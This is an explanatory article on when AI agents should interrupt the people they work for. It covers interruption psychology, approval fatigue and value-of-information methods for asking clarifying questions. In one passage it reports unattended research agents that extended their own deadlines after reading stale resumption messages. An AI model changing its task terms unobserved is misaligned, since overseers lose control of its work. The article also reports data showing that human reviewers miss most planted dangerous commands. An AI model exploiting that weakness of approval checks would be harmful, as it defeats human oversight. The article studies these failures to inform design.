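# Deciding when an AI agent should interrupt a person

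## The decision an agent faces

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, using ordinary software tools such as a web browser, a file editor, an email account or a payment service. A user states a goal, such as moving a firm's customer records into a new program. The agent then chooses a step, takes it, reads the result and chooses the next, until it finishes or cannot continue. Along the way, it faces decisions that the instructions left open. It can make such a decision itself, ask the user, or postpone it.

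Asking the user usually means an interruption, which here is a message, call or prompt from the agent that draws the user away from what they are doing. (Studies of coding agents sometimes use the word for a user stopping the agent.) Interrupting all the time would save the user little work, but an agent that never interrupts will eventually spend a night on the wrong task or send an email the user would have stopped.

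### Working while the user is elsewhere

A question from a chatbot barely interrupts the user, who is already looking at the screen and exchanging messages with it. With an agent, most of the activity happens between the person's messages. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of logs from coding agents, found that the average user request led to around 8 steps and 11 tool calls, and that most steps began when a tool returned a result. Even input labelled as the user's may come from software. In the sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) collected, people wrote 74.8% of the input turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, a personal agent. The surrounding program generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled "heartbeats" that start the agent working again without a request from anyone.

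Companies now sell this as a convenience. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and browser and keep working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out*). Anthropic's competitor, Claude Duet, followed in October. It can check the user's email, calendar and other accounts every few hours and, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent for the small business owner?*, contacts the user only when something needs their approval or attention.

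The longest unattended runs now last a working day. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, and none asked for permission to do anything. The human set the model's access key, opened a terminal window and did nothing else. A separate managing agent sent only fixed messages, most of them telling the research agent to resume after it had hit a usage limit. In three of the five runs, the research agent reacted to an old resumption message as if it had just arrived, and moved its deadline back, by 260 seconds at most. The extensions were trivial, but the agent had changed the terms of its own task while no user was watching.

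Five runs is a small sample, and everyday use looks quite different. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A user can wait that long, so the question of when to interrupt matters mainly for long runs and for people who have several going at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines a week of activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, in June 2026. Nearly 29% of users inside OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point that week, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never had two running at once. If five agents each ask questions at a rate that would be tolerable from one, the user gets a steady stream of them.

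Users who supervise an agent themselves may not know when to check on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise agents on chores such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. One of the agents let its user take control of the screen at any time, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to look. To catch an error as it happened, they had to watch throughout, which defeats the purpose of handing the work over. Most of the nine systems that Zhou and colleagues tried ran whole tasks without a break, and the others paused because they were stuck without something like a password or a card number, so users couldn't rely on an agent to stop after a mistake if it was able to continue.

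An agent can't always be left to finish a task alone. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research assignments worth two to four hours of human work without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. More than half of such assignments still needed a person at some point.

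### From direct control to delegation

Researchers in human-computer interaction were already arguing in the 1990s about how much software should do unasked. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects on the screen and sees the effect at once, so that control and responsibility stay with the person. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wanted software agents that would learn a user's habits and take over chores, because computers were becoming too complex for ordinary people to control every operation themselves. The two debated publicly in 1997. Zhou and colleagues think the spread of AI agents has reopened the dispute.

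In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a middle course called mixed initiative, in which the person and the software can each take the lead. He proposed deciding whether the software should step in by calculating expected utility, which weights possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues point out that his model covered one decision at a time, whereas an agent's task is a series of decisions in which an early mistake spoils later steps.

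In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel applied the same reasoning that year to notifications, mainly of new email. They weighed the harm of distracting the user against the harm of delaying the message. The alerts delivered information that the user would eventually find in the inbox anyway, so an alert's only benefit was what the user gained by reading the message sooner.

An agent's question is harder to place in that scheme, because work depends on the reply. If the user doesn't answer, the agent must proceed on a guess, turn to another part of the task, or stop. Older assistants followed a person through a task and chose when to offer help, whereas a current agent performs the task itself and must choose when to involve the person.

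### Information, permission and warning

An agent may interrupt with a clarifying question when it lacks information that only the user has, such as which of two suppliers they prefer or whether "the Berlin office" means the old address or the new one. If the answer is in last month's email, the agent should read that instead of asking.

An agent may also need permission for a specific action, and it can make an approval request even when it knows exactly what it would do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Claude Duet has a broader rule. According to Anthropic, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), it is designed to check with its user before any payment, signature,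 deletion or outgoing message. The Indian Express reports that Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user agrees.

An agent may also interrupt because it has found something the user would want to know in time to act on it. OpenAI's example of such a warning is a dot that flags a bug which could disrupt a product launch. Warnings are the interruptions most like the email alert of 1999, and they need not delay the agent's own work.

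Designers have reason to distinguish requests for information, requests for permission, and warnings, because they fail in different ways when nobody answers. An agent that lacks information can often proceed on its best guess and state its assumptions in its report. An agent that lacks permission can't take silence as a reason to proceed. A warning achieves nothing if nobody reads it, even if the rest of the task goes well. Users can give permission in advance for a whole class of actions, but it is harder to provide information in advance because nobody can foresee every gap. OpenAI says its dots have become less likely to ask for permission they already have, but it gives no figures.

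One message can warn the user, ask about a preference and request approval, as in "The hotel is full; the one next door costs $40 more; shall I book it?" A plain progress report does none of these. Engadget reported in *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) that Dot agents can now text their users unprompted with updates on the tasks they have taken on. An update that calls for no action only informs the user, but it draws on the same attention as a question.

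### What the agent can do

Suppose a user asks an agent on Tuesday morning to move a small firm's customer records into a new program by Friday, and then goes into a day of meetings. At eleven o'clock the agent finds 400 records that look like duplicates. It has these options:

- Act. The agent merges the duplicates and carries on, and the user may never hear of it.
- Act and report later. It merges them, keeps a copy of the originals, and lists the change in its final report.
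- Hold the question. It sets the 400 records aside, moves the others, and asks at a better moment. That might be a breakpoint, a moment between two units of the user's work when an interruption disrupts less, such as the gap between two meetings. It might be a checkpoint, a planned point in the task at which the user checks the work so far.
- Message. It sends the question at once and works on other records while it waits.
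- Call. It rings the user, who has to decide on the spot whether to leave the meeting.
- Pause. It stops the whole task, or the part that depends on the answer.

Agents can combine these options. An agent that pauses should usually also send a message. In Anthropic's description of agents, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, agents pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet an obstacle. Pausing silently is a poor choice, because the user comes out of the last meeting at five to find that nothing has happened since eleven. If nobody answers the message, the agent can escalate by using a more intrusive channel or contacting another person. Designers can also set an interruption budget, which caps the number of optional questions an agent may ask during one task. A question is optional if the agent could manage without the answer.

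Agents should act first and report later more often than this option's modest place on the list suggests. The user only has to read a line, at a time they choose. According to Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, business agents already keep a running log of each step alongside their alerts for approval, so they already have a way to report. This option works only for actions that somebody can still reverse after reading the report.

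### What the choice depends on

Risk is the probability that an action is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is, including the effort of undoing it. If an agent estimates a 5% chance that a merge is wrong, and repairing it would take two hours, the risk is six minutes of work. If the agent permanently deleted the originals, and the firm needed forty hours to re-enter the data after a mistake, the same 5% chance would make the risk two hours.

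The agent has to weigh this against the interruption cost, which is the time, errors and strain that an interruption imposes on the person, expressed in one unit such as money or minutes. If a message takes up ten minutes of the user's time, including the time needed to refocus on the meeting, the agent should not send one to avoid an expected loss of six minutes, but it should send one before a deletion with an expected loss of two hours. This assumes that the user knows the answer. More exactly, the benefit of asking is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before making it. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said, that value is zero and there is no reason to ask a clarifying question.

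Urgency is the rate at which loss grows while a decision waits. The duplicates are barely urgent on Tuesday but quite urgent by Friday morning, and a discount that expires at noon is very urgent at 11:30. Agents do not judge urgency reliably. Anthropic acknowledged at Duet's launch that the agent can get it wrong, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

The last quantity is availability, which covers both the probability that a person can attend and reply at a given moment and how much doing so would disrupt them. It changes by the hour, so a user who would lose ten minutes to a message at eleven might lose only one at half past twelve, during lunch.

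As a rough rule, an agent should interrupt when the harm an answer is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption of asking at that moment. It should hold the question if better timing would help the user more than the delay would harm them. The exception is when the user or developer requires approval for an action. The agent must then ask, however small it thinks the risk is, because its estimate of the risk may be wrong.

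## What interruptions and repeated requests do to people

The example of the duplicate records assumed that a message takes ten minutes of the user's time. Researchers have tried for decades to measure how much time people lose to an interruption, and their results range from about two seconds to more than twenty minutes, largely because they timed different things. Besides losing time, people who see a great many requests for approval read each one less carefully, and may approve one they should have refused.

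### How people lose their place and find it again

After an interruption, people have to remember what they were about to do. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued that goals, meaning mental representations of intentions such as "finish the paragraph on March sales", are ordinary memories. Each goal has a level of activation, roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active one directs what the person does next. Psychologists had often modelled goals instead as a stack, like plates, where taking off the top one reveals the next in perfect condition.

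Suppose someone is writing a sales report when an agent asks which of two suppliers to use. On this account, the interruption goes as follows:

1. A notification sounds. For a few seconds the writer knows about the question but has not turned to it. Altmann and Trafton call this gap the interruption lag. The writer can use it to finish a phrase or note what comes next.
2. The writer turns to the question and suspends the goal of finishing the paragraph. The new goal takes a moment to establish, because it must become more active than the goals already in memory.
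3. The old goal decays while the writer attends to something else. Answering also creates new goals, such as finding last year's invoices, and these compete with the old one.
4. The writer goes back to the report and needs a cue to revive the old goal. A half-finished sentence will do, provided that the writer noticed it before leaving and can see it on returning.
5. The writer types the next word. The time between finishing with the question and taking this first action is the resumption lag.

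Activation also fluctuates at random in the model, so people occasionally pick up the wrong goal even when the right one is still strong.

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured the resumption lag, the time people take to make their first action after returning from an interruption. In the study, 96 students played a game in which they sent tanks with limited fuel and ammunition against a series of targets. Thirty times in an hour of play, they had to leave the game and spend 30 to 45 seconds classifying radar contacts as friendly or hostile. The resumption lag averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. The extra two seconds could matter to a pilot but hardly matter to someone writing a report.

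The same experiments tested whether cues help. During the interruption lag, some students could see the game and others saw a blank screen. Those who could see the game had a clearly shorter resumption lag only when the warning lasted eight seconds. When Altmann and Trafton pooled all four warning lengths, the benefit narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is thin evidence for giving people a few seconds' notice, though the idea is sensible.

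The evidence is better for keeping interruptions short and easy. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found in three experiments that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found the same with a planning puzzle. An agent has some control over this through how it words its question. A user can answer "Supplier A is $200 cheaper and supplier B delivers two days sooner; which do you want?" in a few seconds. If the agent asks "How should I handle the supplier problem?", the user has to read old emails to answer, and meanwhile starts to forget the paragraph they were working on.

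### From seconds to minutes

Office workers don't go straight back to what they were doing after an interruption. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer activity by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. The participants received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. They switched to the message within 15 seconds of 41% of the email alerts and 71% of the instant-message alerts.

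After an email alert, study participants took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. When they had responded to the alert at once, they needed another sixteen and a half minutes to get back to where they had been in their work. For instant messages, the two phases lasted about eight and eleven minutes. Much of this time had little to do with the message that triggered the alert. Once participants were in their email program, they opened and wrote other messages at several times their usual rate. In interviews afterwards, they were largely unaware of how long these detours lasted.

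The average of sixteen and a half minutes has a standard deviation of more than 27 minutes, so some very long absences raise it. After 27% of alerts, people spent more than two hours away from the window they had been using. Iqbal and Horvitz had no comparison group working without alerts. They assumed that an alert caused any switch that came within 15 seconds of it, but everyone they interviewed habitually checked email unprompted, so some of them may have been about to look anyway.

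Participants returned sooner to windows that stayed mostly visible than to windows covered by other programs. This fits the memory account, in which a visible cue reminds people of their goal, but people may also leave a window visible because they plan to return to it.

How much an agent's question disrupts the user probably depends on where the user has to go to reply. A user who goes to the inbox to answer a question also sees the other emails there. A question with two buttons in the notification itself might delay the user by only the few seconds seen in the laboratory, though the 2007 study did not test that.

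### Interrupting between steps

An agent can also reduce the disruption by choosing when to interrupt. If the memory account is right, waiting for a breakpoint should help, because someone who has just finished a step has less to hold in mind. Choosing a breakpoint is difficult because work contains breakpoints of every size, from the end of a sentence to the end of a project.

For *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey showed 25 people screen recordings of office tasks and had them mark the breakpoints where one step ended and the next began. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breakpoints most viewers agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step. In a document-editing task, the predicted best moment was just after the person had corrected a mistake, and the predicted worst was while they were typing the correction.

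Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for publications. They did some tasks without interruption. During the others, a full-screen window showed a news paragraph, and they had to choose a headline for it. The window appeared at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment or a random one. The students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when interrupted at the worst moment than at the best. They also rated the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moment.

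The timing made no significant difference to how long the tasks took or to the resumption lag. Adamczyk and Bailey's log recorded events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed differences of the size that Altmann and Trafton measured. Iqbal and Horvitz report, however, that Iqbal and Bailey found that people take longer to resume, and feel worse, when interrupted during periods of high mental workload.

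Comparing the best moments with the worst also slightly overstates the benefit of waiting for a breakpoint. An agent that ignores timing interrupts at random, so it will sometimes pick a good moment by luck. Compared with random timing, the only significant benefit of the best moment was lower time pressure. The worst moment in the video task was also unusually bad, because the window covered the clip while it was still playing. Still, the ratings all favored the best moment, and waiting for someone to finish a correction delays an agent by almost nothing. Detecting the breakpoint is harder and requires software that can follow what the user is doing.

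### Faster work under more stress

Some people speed up when they expect interruptions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, played a personnel manager catching up on email after a holiday. Each answered one batch of 12 emails undisturbed and two more batches while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes. The supervisor asked either personnel questions or unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

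| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors in emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The times exclude the minutes spent dealing with the supervisor, so the participants did not necessarily finish sooner. Their emails in the same-topic batch were also about 7% shorter, which could account for much of the 11% saving in time. But they made no more errors and were no less polite, so they do seem to have compensated for the interruptions, though with more stress, frustration and effort. They had to keep this up for only about 20 minutes at a time, and Mark and her co-authors could not say whether people would adapt over a longer period or feel steadily worse.

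Questions on the same topic as a person's work were no less disruptive than unrelated questions, such as those about hot dogs. Designers therefore have reason to doubt that a question is harmless because it concerns the project already on a user's screen. Office workers in earlier fieldwork by Mark's group had described same-topic interruptions as helpful, so a user may welcome a question and still be disrupted by it as much as by an unrelated one.

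The stress result is not settled. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports that interruptions lengthened the work and left stress unchanged, which contradicts the earlier findings on both time and stress. Altmann and Trafton offer one reason why such studies disagree about time. People can make up for lost seconds by working harder between interruptions, so timing the whole task can hide the delay, whereas the resumption lag measures it before they can catch up.

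A user's output can therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent asks too much. A user who answers every question and still delivers a report on time may be miserable while doing so.

### Where the 23 minutes comes from

Articles about distraction often misreport a 23-minute figure from Gloria Mark, the UC Irvine researcher who ran the email experiment. They say people need that long to refocus after an interruption, but she did not measure how long people take to refocus. UC Irvine's own *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus* repeats a version from Forbes, in which it takes more than 23 minutes "to fully regain focus".

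In an interview with Gallup, Mark explained her team's finding that people took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work. The team had shadowed 36 managers, financial analysts, software developers and other office workers for three days, timing every activity to the second. The workers returned to 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, usually after working on about two other tasks. The average therefore measures time away from the interrupted work, including time spent on other tasks, and excludes work they did not return to that day. Mark's team did not measure when anyone regained focus.

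The same group reported a similar pattern in *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an observational study of 24 information workers. The workers interrupted, or were drawn away from, 57% of their pieces of work, and typically did more than two other activities before returning.

The popular version is also implausible because the workers Mark described to Gallup switched projects every ten and a half minutes on average. If they had needed 23 minutes to regain concentration after each switch, they would hardly ever have concentrated. They also caused 44% of the interruptions themselves.

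If a designer assumed that every question delays the user by 23 minutes, the agent would ask far too rarely. When a user answers the agent, then returns a call and reads the news, the agent is responsible for only part of the delay. Assuming the two seconds from the tank game would be just as wrong, because that figure leaves out reading the question, thinking about it and any detour afterwards. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for a message that leads someone to check their inbox, but probably too high for a question they can answer with one tap. Nobody in these studies was answering an AI agent, so a designer would do better to measure the delay among the agent's own users.

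### When approval becomes a habit

People learn from earlier approval requests what to expect of the next one. If the first fifty were harmless, the fifty-first looks harmless too. Habituation is the psychological term for a response that weakens as a stimulus is repeated.

People have long dismissed computer security warnings, though not all warnings equally. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked past at most a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up passwords). Habituation may explain some of this, but so may the design of the warnings and how often they were false.

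Hospitals have the same problem with higher stakes. Staff who hear alarms all day, most of which need no action, may respond slowly or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Prescribing software adds its own alerts, for instance when two drugs interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. But a doctor who has dismissed twenty pointless alerts that morning may also dismiss an important one, such as an allergy warning.

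Software developers now face this problem when they use AI agents that write code. By default, Claude Code originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

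Users also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Some of those rules are surely sensible, since nobody needs to approve the same harmless test repeatedly. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and a user who switches off every check to avoid trivial requests also loses the chance to refuse a serious one.

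### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. For example, two people might each receive 1,000 requests and approve 97% of them. The first receives 30 dangerous requests and refuses only those. The second receives five dangerous requests, approves them all, and refuses 30 harmless ones because this person would rather do things another way.

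Someone who refuses 3% of requests can have stopped at most three dangerous actions in every hundred requests. If ten of those hundred were dangerous, the person let at least seven through. To learn more from the refusal rate, one has to know which requests deserved a refusal.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have improved and made fewer requests worth refusing. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also contains far more to disagree with than a single command, and someone can reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design.

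Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a request whose correct answer it knew. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

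This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because every one of those approvals was a mistake. It probably overstates how careless people are with their own work. The testers were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. The decline from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the command's position at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automatic check, the default. Even so, a reviewer who misses more than four in five obvious dangers offers little protection, and that would still be largely true if the real miss rate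 were considerably lower.

### One harmful request in two hundred

If people miss dangerous requests because they see too many, showing them fewer might make them safer, even if the software that removes requests sometimes makes mistakes. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

An agent makes 200 requests in a day, and one is harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all 200 catches the harmful one half the time. Now suppose that a filter lets 180 requests go ahead automatically and passes 20 to the reviewer. The filter keeps the harmful request among those 20 with a probability of 90%. With so few to read, the reviewer is more alert and catches it 90% of the time if it is there. The chance of catching it is then

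0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%.

The reviewer reads a tenth as many requests, and the chance of missing the harmful one falls from 50% to 19%. The filter accounts for 10 of those 19 percentage points and the reviewer for the other 9.

An observer could learn very little from the approval rate about how carefully someone reviews requests. If one of 200 requests should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who never looked would approve 100%.

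This result assumes that the reviewer's catch rate rises from 50% to 90% when there are fewer requests. If it stayed at 50%, the chance of catching the harmful request would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, compared with 50% without a filter. The reviewer has to catch at least 56% of the harmful requests that get through this filter for it to be safer than reading everything.

Results from Anthropic's testers give some support for the idea that filtering would help reviewers catch more harmful requests, but nowhere near 90% of them. Reviewers caught 17% early on and 5% after 50 prompts. If filtering restored the early rate, and the filter passed on 90% of harmful requests, about 15% would be caught overall, which is three times the later rate but still very poor. Reviewers may need requests that are easier to judge, as well as fewer of them. Each request could state the consequence first, since "This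 deletes the only copy of 400 customer records" is harder to approve without thinking than the command that does it. A filter could also make reviewers less alert if they assume it has already caught anything serious.

Even a reviewer who did not improve would have 180 fewer interruptions. If the harmful action were easy to undo, a firm might reasonably accept 45% instead of 50% to save the reviewer that much time.

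## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of not asking

To decide whether to ask a question, an agent needs to estimate how much the question would disrupt the person and how much harm it might prevent. In 1999, Horvitz and colleagues worked out how a program could calculate both for email alerts, where it only chooses between showing the user a message now and leaving it in the inbox. Evaluating a question takes one more step, because the agent must also consider what the user might reply and whether the reply would change what it does.

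### What an alert is worth

A program can't be certain whether its user is concentrating. Horvitz and colleagues had theirs assign a probability to each of several states of attention, such as writing, sitting in a meeting or chatting with a colleague. It then calculates:

expected cost of alerting = sum of (probability of each state × cost of the alert in that state)

An alert's form also affects how much it disrupts the user. A window that covers their work until they close it disrupts them more than one that appears briefly and fades.

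The program also has to estimate how urgent the message is. Horvitz and colleagues sorted messages into classes and gave each class a loss per hour. They then averaged these losses, weighting each by the probability that the message belonged to that class.

The value of an alert also depends on how soon the user would check for messages unprompted. The time between one such check and the next is the inspection interval. This gives two more formulas:

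value of alerting = expected loss by the time the user would look unprompted − loss already incurred

net value of alerting = value of alerting − expected cost of alerting

The program should send the alert if the net value is positive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent learns at 14:00 that a supplier has moved a delivery. There is a 20% chance that the news is urgent and delay costs the user $30 an hour, and an 80% chance that it is routine and delay costs $1 an hour. The expected cost of delay is (0.2 × $30) + (0.8 × $1) = $6.80 an hour.

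The user last checked messages at 13:45 and is equally likely to check again at 14:15 or 15:15. The news would wait 45 minutes on average, so an immediate alert is worth 0.75 × $6.80 = $5.10.

The agent also estimates a 70% chance that the user is writing a report, when an alert would cost $8, and a 30% chance that they are chatting, when it would cost $1. The expected cost of alerting is $5.90. The net value is −$0.80, so the agent should leave the news in the inbox. If the chance that the news was pressing rose to 40%, the alert would be worth $9.45 and the agent should send it.

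Several messages together can justify an alert even when none of them would alone. If the agent had three equally important pieces of news, an alert listing all three would be worth $15.30. Reading the longer alert might cost the user $9, leaving a net value of $6.30. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values this way can exaggerate the benefit when several messages are about the same thing.

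To test how well a program could estimate urgency, one of the researchers scored 200 emails by hand. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with those scores. That is impressive for 1999, but it shows agreement with only one person about one inbox, and the test didn't measure the cost of interrupting that person.

A steady hourly loss also describes deadlines poorly, because a discount that expires at noon keeps its full value until then and loses all of it at once. Horvitz and colleagues give a more general formula for such cases, which subtracts the value of the best action that will remain available later from the value of the best action available now.

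### What an answer is worth

An agent that alerts a user to an email already has the useful information, but an agent that asks a question has to estimate the question's value before knowing the reply. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out a way to do this in their 1961 book on statistical decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues adapted it for language model agents in *Value of Information* (2026).

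Suppose an agent has to book one of two flights. It is 80% sure that the user wants the earlier one, and a wrong ticket would cost $400. This set of probabilities is the agent's belief. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best action under that belief:

value of acting now = highest, over all actions, of the sum of (probability of each thing the user might want × value of the action in that case)

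Booking the earlier flight has an expected value of −$80, and booking the later one −$320. The value of acting now is therefore −$80.

The agent next considers a question. For each possible reply, it works out what it would then believe and which action would be best. It averages the values of those best actions according to how likely each reply is:

value after asking = sum of (probability of each reply × value of the best action after that reply)

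value of information = value after asking − value of acting now

If the agent asks "Which flight do you want?" and gets a correct answer, it will book the right ticket, so the value after asking is zero. The value without asking is −$80, so the value of information is 0 − (−$80) = $80. The agent should ask if the question costs less than that.

Now suppose the agent asks "Do you have plans for dinner?" instead. It considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. A "yes" would make it 90% sure of the earlier flight, and a "no" would make it 70% sure, so it would book the earlier flight either way. The expected loss after asking is (0.5 × $40) + (0.5 × $120) = $80, the same as before, so the value of information is zero.

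Many earlier methods would still have assigned that question some value, because they choose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared value-of-information reasoning with uncertainty-based methods on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the paper's value-of-information method answered about as accurately as the uncertainty-based alternatives, which asked for 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications.

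### The procedure for a language model

An agent rarely has a table of probabilities for what its user wants. Dong and colleagues get the probabilities by prompting the language model for them, with no extra training. Their agent works as follows:

1. It reads the instruction and any conversation so far, and assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected value under those probabilities.
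3. It considers a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. In the guessing and diagnosis tasks, the prompt requests five candidates at a time.
4. For each question, it predicts how a user would reply under each possibility from step 1. From these predictions it calculates the probability of each reply.
5. It imagines receiving each reply in turn, estimates its probabilities again, and finds the new best action. This gives the value of the question, from which it subtracts the cost of asking.
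6. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it, adds the real reply to the conversation, and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it takes the best action. It also acts if it reaches a fixed limit on the number of questions.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four kinds of task:

| Task | What the agent had to work out | Reward |
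|---|---|---|
| Animal guessing | Which of 100 animals, using yes/no questions | 1 for a correct guess |
| Medical diagnosis | Which of 15 conditions, using real doctor-patient chat histories | 10 for a correct diagnosis |
| Flight recommendation | Which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices | Depends on the user's preferences |
| Online shopping | Which product a user wanted, after the researchers had removed details such as size or color | 0 to 1, graded by another model |

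They compared it with four simpler policies. The first asked no questions, and the second asked a fixed number. The third let the agent decide whether it was confident enough to act. The fourth had the agent ask questions until its stated confidence reached a threshold, such as 90%.

The researchers tried several settings of the fixed number and the threshold, and compared their method with whichever setting did best. They report that their method matched or beat the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because a designer wouldn't normally know the best setting in advance. On flights, for example, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the GPT-4.1 agent using value of information scored 0.35 after an average of about one and a half questions. The best competitors scored 0.32 and asked three or four questions every time.

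The count of 18 seems to include small deficits as matches. In the shopping task, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 0.52, while a GPT-4.1 agent that asked nothing scored 0.54.

The largest reported gain is 1.36 points, in Gemini's combined score on animals and diagnoses at a cost of 0.05 per question. The value-of-information agent scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for an agent that always asked five questions. In an appendix with recalculated scores, the gain for the same comparison is only 0.26 points, with 4.05 for the value-of-information agent and 3.79 for the best competitor.

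Dong and colleagues describe the 1.36 points as a gain in "high-cost settings", but their method did worse than its best competitor when they raised the cost further. At 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38 and the competitor scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, so asking nothing would have scored higher. The results support the method as a sensible default for someone who can't tune a threshold for every task, but they don't show that it reliably stops asking soon enough when the cost per question is high.

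### Why one confidence threshold cannot suit every decision

Whether an agent should act without asking depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely an error is. The simplest policy for a designer is to let the agent act whenever its confidence is above some level, say 90%, but this accounts only for the likelihood.

In the earlier example of duplicate customer records, a message takes up ten minutes and a bad merge wastes 120, so the agent should ask before merging only if the chance of an error is above 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%. A mistaken deletion would waste 2,400 minutes, so the agent should delete without asking only if the chance of an error is below about 0.4%.

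An agent that is 95% sure should therefore merge without asking but ask before deleting. With a fixed threshold of 90%, it would do both without asking, and with one of 99%, it would ask about both. No single threshold gives the right answer in both cases unless the agent's confidence differs between them.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz had already derived thresholds from costs and benefits. His example, LookOut, read an email and estimated the probability that its user wanted to schedule a meeting. The program did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz set each threshold at the probability where two neighboring options had the same expected value. The thresholds therefore depended on the situation. If the user was deep in other work, an unwanted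 calendar window did more harm, so the program needed a higher probability before opening one.

LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. That is fine when the stakes hardly vary, as with calendar windows. But a threshold implies an assumption about the costs, even if nobody has written it down. A threshold of 90%, for instance, is correct only when an error costs ten times as much as a question.

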